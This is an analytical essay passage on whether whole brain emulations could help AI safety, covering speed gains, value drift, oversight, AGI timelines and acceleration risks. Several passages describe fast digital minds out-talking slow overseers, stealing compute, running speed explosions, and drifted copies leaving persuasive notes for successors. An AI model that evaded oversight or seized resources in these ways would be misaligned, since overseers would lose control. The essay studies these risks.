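Holden Karnofsky is more interested in reflection. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, he imagines people sending out temporary, sped-up copies of themselves to study a question in philosophy or psychology and report back. The copies could also hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races and genders, to check whether prejudice was affecting their judgement.

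These plans assume that uploads keep the original people's values, that more thinking time will solve the problem, and that the fast minds stay trustworthy for as long as they run.

### Ten researchers for one year

Suppose ten safety researchers run at k = 100 for one calendar year. If their work is limited only by how fast they think, each does 100 years of work, for a total of 1,000 researcher-years.

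Now suppose that half the work is experiments that the uploads can't speed up. A project that would take humans a year needs six months of experiments and six months of thought. The uploads finish the thinking in less than two days but still need six months for the experiments, so they get only about twice as much done as a human team. Amdahl's law gives the gain for other proportions of experiment and thought, with k in place of the number of processors.

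The table shows how much ten uploads could do in a calendar year. It includes k = 5 because *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early uploads could run no faster than that.

| Share of work tied to ordinary speed | Researcher-years at k = 5 | Researcher-years at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 48 | 503 |
| 10% | 36 | 92 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 |

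Extreme speed therefore adds little unless the work needs almost nothing from the outside world. In AI safety research, uploads could develop theory at full speed, but they would have to run an AI system to test it, and a month-long training run would last more than eight subjective years at k = 100. They could run many experiments at once, but they couldn't use the results of one to design the next any sooner. In the half-and-half case, each researcher would spend about 99 of the 100 subjective years waiting, unless they paused themselves.

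Cost would also be a problem at first. At an estimated $40,000 an hour each, ten uploads would cost $3.5 billion a year and do at most 50 researcher-years of work. The same money would hire almost 9,000 human researchers at $200 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. The uploads would be worth the price only for a long chain of reasoning that one mind had to follow from start to finish, and at k = 5 each upload would experience only five years of working time per calendar year.

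### Would an upload keep the person's values?

Because brains are chaotic, no upload would do exactly what the original person would have done. Yudkowsky suggests that an upload is good enough if its work is worth nearly as much as the original person's would have been. An upload would fail this test if a slight error in modelling serotonin turned a kind person into a psychopath.

Deciding what an upload should preserve requires judging what matters. For example, one could say that a brain's synapses compute whether the total number of their activations is odd or even, but nobody would mind if an upload got that wrong.

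An AI that checked its method by simulating millions of whole brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and then killing them. Yudkowsky would prefer that it test single neurons and small circuits, up to perhaps two cortical columns (clusters of neurons that work together). If these behaved correctly, the AI could infer that a whole brain would too.

The weakness of such a test is that small errors may add up. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs, and the model gets each one wrong by 1%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by

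1% / √10,000 = 0.01%

If every input is 1% too strong, the total is also 1% too strong, which is a hundred times the typical error in the total when the input errors are random. A test that examined one synapse at a time would rate a model with this shared error as highly as one with random errors. Yudkowsky gives the example of an upload whose synapses all release slightly too much serotonin.

Errors in an upload's learning rules could be harder to catch. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas antidepressants, sedatives and even a small genetic difference can change someone's emotions, memory or style of thinking. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first and then change as if it had been taking a drug for years.

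To find out how an upload behaves after a subjective century, developers would have to run one for that long. At k = 100, the test would take a year, as long as the project itself, which is a serious problem for a plan meant to save time.

### A century with nine colleagues

Even a perfect upload would change with experience. In the example, each researcher would live for a hundred years with nine colleagues, and news from outside would arrive at a hundredth of the usual rate. Even the longest comparable experiments on people have been much shorter. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, and one of them reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. Uploads at k = 100 would experience 520 days in just over five days of outside time.

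A larger group with a rich virtual world might cope better, but its values could still drift away from everyone else's. Some change would be welcome, since there is little point in deliberating for decades if nobody may change their mind. But people outside might be unable to tell whether a surprising moral conclusion came from wisdom or from long isolation.

Minds might also become less flexible with experience. Hanson's *The Age of Em* argued that this would happen to uploads even on hardware that never wore out, so they would eventually retire and younger copies would replace them. Human evidence is mixed. A December 2025 study quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *READY, FIRE, AIM* found that fluid intelligence, which depends little on earlier learning, peaks near age 20, while career success typically peaks between 55 and 60. MIT's *Rise and fall of cognitive skills* reports that the ability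 to recognise faces improves until the early thirties. Experience seems to make up for some losses for decades, but nobody knows whether it would still do so at 150. An upload might avoid the decline caused by ageing cells and blood vessels, but not any caused by learning itself.

Overseers could limit these changes with Shulman's method of regularly replacing copies from a trusted snapshot. Restarting the researchers every subjective year would mean restarting them every 3.65 calendar days. Each new copy would be young and have its original values, but it would learn from earlier copies only what they had written down. No copy could build up ten years of understanding, which was one reason to run them fast. A copy whose values had drifted could also leave persuasive notes for its successors.

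### Power over slower people

Fast minds would have a large advantage over the people they were supposed to protect. At the rate assumed earlier, reviewing all the thoughts of ten uploads at k = 100 would take 3,000 overseers, so people would probably review only the uploads' proposals. The uploads could spend months of subjective time preparing for each conversation, and overseers might come to accept advice they couldn't evaluate.

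Well-intentioned uploads could still cause accidents. If each upload had a 1 in 10,000 chance per subjective year of making a catastrophic mistake, ten of them would have about a 10% chance of making at least one in a subjective century. Fast minds would have more time to check their work, which would help with errors in reasoning but less with a false belief that all ten shared.

The people who chose the uploads would also have enormous influence. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes how the leader of a government of digital people could keep it in power permanently by programming the virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take over. The same method could permanently protect human rights, and Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, depending on how it was set up. The risk of permanent rule counts against giving a small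 group great power quickly, even if its members are admirable.

The group might also grow more powerful than anyone intended. In a speed explosion, uploads keep building faster computers for themselves. The time needed to make chips would slow this process, but uploads could also run faster by improving their software, which doesn't require new chips. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Software for running brains might improve much less, but a group with a speed limit would still need a rule about using its own improvements.

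Uploads might also steal the computing they wanted, a danger that Eckersley and Sandberg emphasise. Sotala estimates that an upload that hacked into personal computers could run 12,000 copies of itself on them, assuming that a mind needs only 10¹³ operations a second. If a mind needs 3 × 10¹⁷, the low end of the 2026 estimate, the same computers couldn't run even one copy. Theft of data-centre computing would be a more realistic danger from early uploads.

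If computers can be made secure, Eckersley and Sandberg favour developing emulation openly, with shared methods and free software. If they can't, openness may add to the danger. They also think, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first population of uploads would then be larger. A larger population would give any one group less power, but it would be harder to limit to trusted people.

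### Many copies of one trusted person

An organisation could copy one trusted person instead of having to trust ten different people. Shulman argues that this could produce a superorganism, a group of related uploads whose members are willing to die for its shared aims. A government could use copies of one trusted snapshot as its police, soldiers and officials. Such a force could ban dangerous weapons, protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

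Superorganisms might help rival states trust each other. Each state could contribute copies to a joint inspection team that watched both sides for treaty violations. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes in them. Returning the inspectors to an earlier snapshot after each visit would stop them from taking military secrets home.

But superorganisms could also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism might accept it because it could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware.

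Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and less useful than Shulman thinks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into one mind. Constantly replacing these copies with new ones from a single snapshot would therefore hold back innovation. Hanson adds that small teams and firms already achieve strong loyalty, and that property rights, contracts and trade let large numbers of people with different values cooperate.

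Hanson's reply is persuasive about an economy, which needs many specialists, but weaker about guards or inspectors, who do short, similar jobs in which reliable loyalty may matter more than new ideas. In any case, the first superorganisms would have to be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads.

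Copying one person also loses much of the value of a second opinion. If ten different researchers each independently have a 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten billion. If ten copies share the blind spot that causes the mistake, the chance stays close to 10%.

### If advanced AI comes first

Early supporters hoped uploads would arrive before advanced AI and help make it safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises how he assessed this hope. Uploads would be more familiar than AI, but modified uploads might not be. They might inherit human values, but humans aren't always kind, and copying someone's values accurately might take more detail than copying their ability to work. Uploads might also make the change to machine intelligence more gradual, though Bostrom wasn't sure.

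Even if uploads arrived safely, the world would probably face a second transition when someone built a more capable AI. Uploads could make that transition less sudden because they would already be fast and numerous. They might also find the AI easier to control because its abilities would be closer to their own. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that its effect on the total danger was unclear.

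AI has since moved far ahead of brain emulation. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the programming and some of the research at the companies that build them, while nobody had faithfully emulated even a worm. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Saad (2025), a philosopher, calls progress towards detailed human emulation modest by comparison and says such emulation may be decades away. The Asimov Press essay's optimistic estimate for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years.

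In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the work would take at least six months, and probably more than a year, even with help from superintelligent AI. Researchers would still have to grow neurons and measure how they learn, test the method on mice, and slice and scan a human brain. More capable AI could shorten the analysis, but not the time cells take to mature.

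The proposal therefore now depends on someone stopping AI development long enough to build uploads. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats emulation as a form of enhanced human labour that could help solve the remaining safety problems. The main attraction of emulation is that uploads would have human motives by default. Carlsmith says that a global pause might have to come first, and that a specialised scientific AI could then help develop emulation.

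*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is doubtful even about this version. If a pause has a chance h of collapsing each month and uploads take T months to build, finishing them Δ months sooner matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months. For a small Δ, the chance of that is roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The chance that early funding makes the difference is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ / (eT). A long, stable pause would let uploads arrive without the funding, and a very short one would end before they were ready even with it. The post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives would save about 0.3 months out of 12, which makes the chance at most 0.9%. It also gives a guess of only 1% for the chance that uploads would be useful and countries would agree to a pause. The inputs are very uncertain, but the calculation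 shows how little early funding would achieve if it saves so little time.

The post also questions whether an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI, since developers can inspect, train and test AI systems more thoroughly than uploads. But developers still can't rule out hidden intentions in an AI. People have much more experience with human motives, though none with humans who think a hundred times faster than everyone else.

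Hopes for emulation have shifted towards its scientific uses. The Asimov Press essay says that its author became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer but is now less sure that it would help. The essay instead emphasises testing ideas about mental illness on a model before trying them on living brains, and studying how neural activity relates to personality and consciousness. Uploads might also help a society reflect on its values in the longer term, when there is less need to hurry.

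### Could brain research speed up AI?

Work on emulation could also make the problem worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human upload would be very helpful, but argues that researchers would first produce partial emulations, which AI companies could use to build more capable systems. A brain's learning methods are probably easier to reproduce than a whole person, so companies might get the abilities without the values. The essay suggests that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the emulation problem would be harmful, and that most projects would stop in that range.

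Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would add to the danger. A developer might produce something that behaves like a person for 30 seconds but slowly becomes less human, because a trained substitute has replaced some of the brain's own ways of learning. Leaving out learning would reveal less to AI companies, but according to the essay, the result would probably be only about as useful as a language model.

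According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because researchers could copy a brain without learning how its algorithms work. The essay argues that copying without this understanding is unlikely to succeed, and that researchers would have to test models of neurons and small circuits along the way. It adds that a method that could copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one sooner.

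The evidence so far suggests that emulation research speeds up AI only slightly. The essay says that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The essay attributes the slow transfer to the difficulty of neuroscience. It also points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist says the aim is to discover the brain's core algorithm.

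The risk would be greater during a pause. If governments limited ordinary AI research but allowed emulation, companies would have a strong reason to look for useful algorithms in brain data. So a pause meant to give people time to build trusted uploads would also have to cover partial emulations, and therefore many of the experiments needed to build the uploads.
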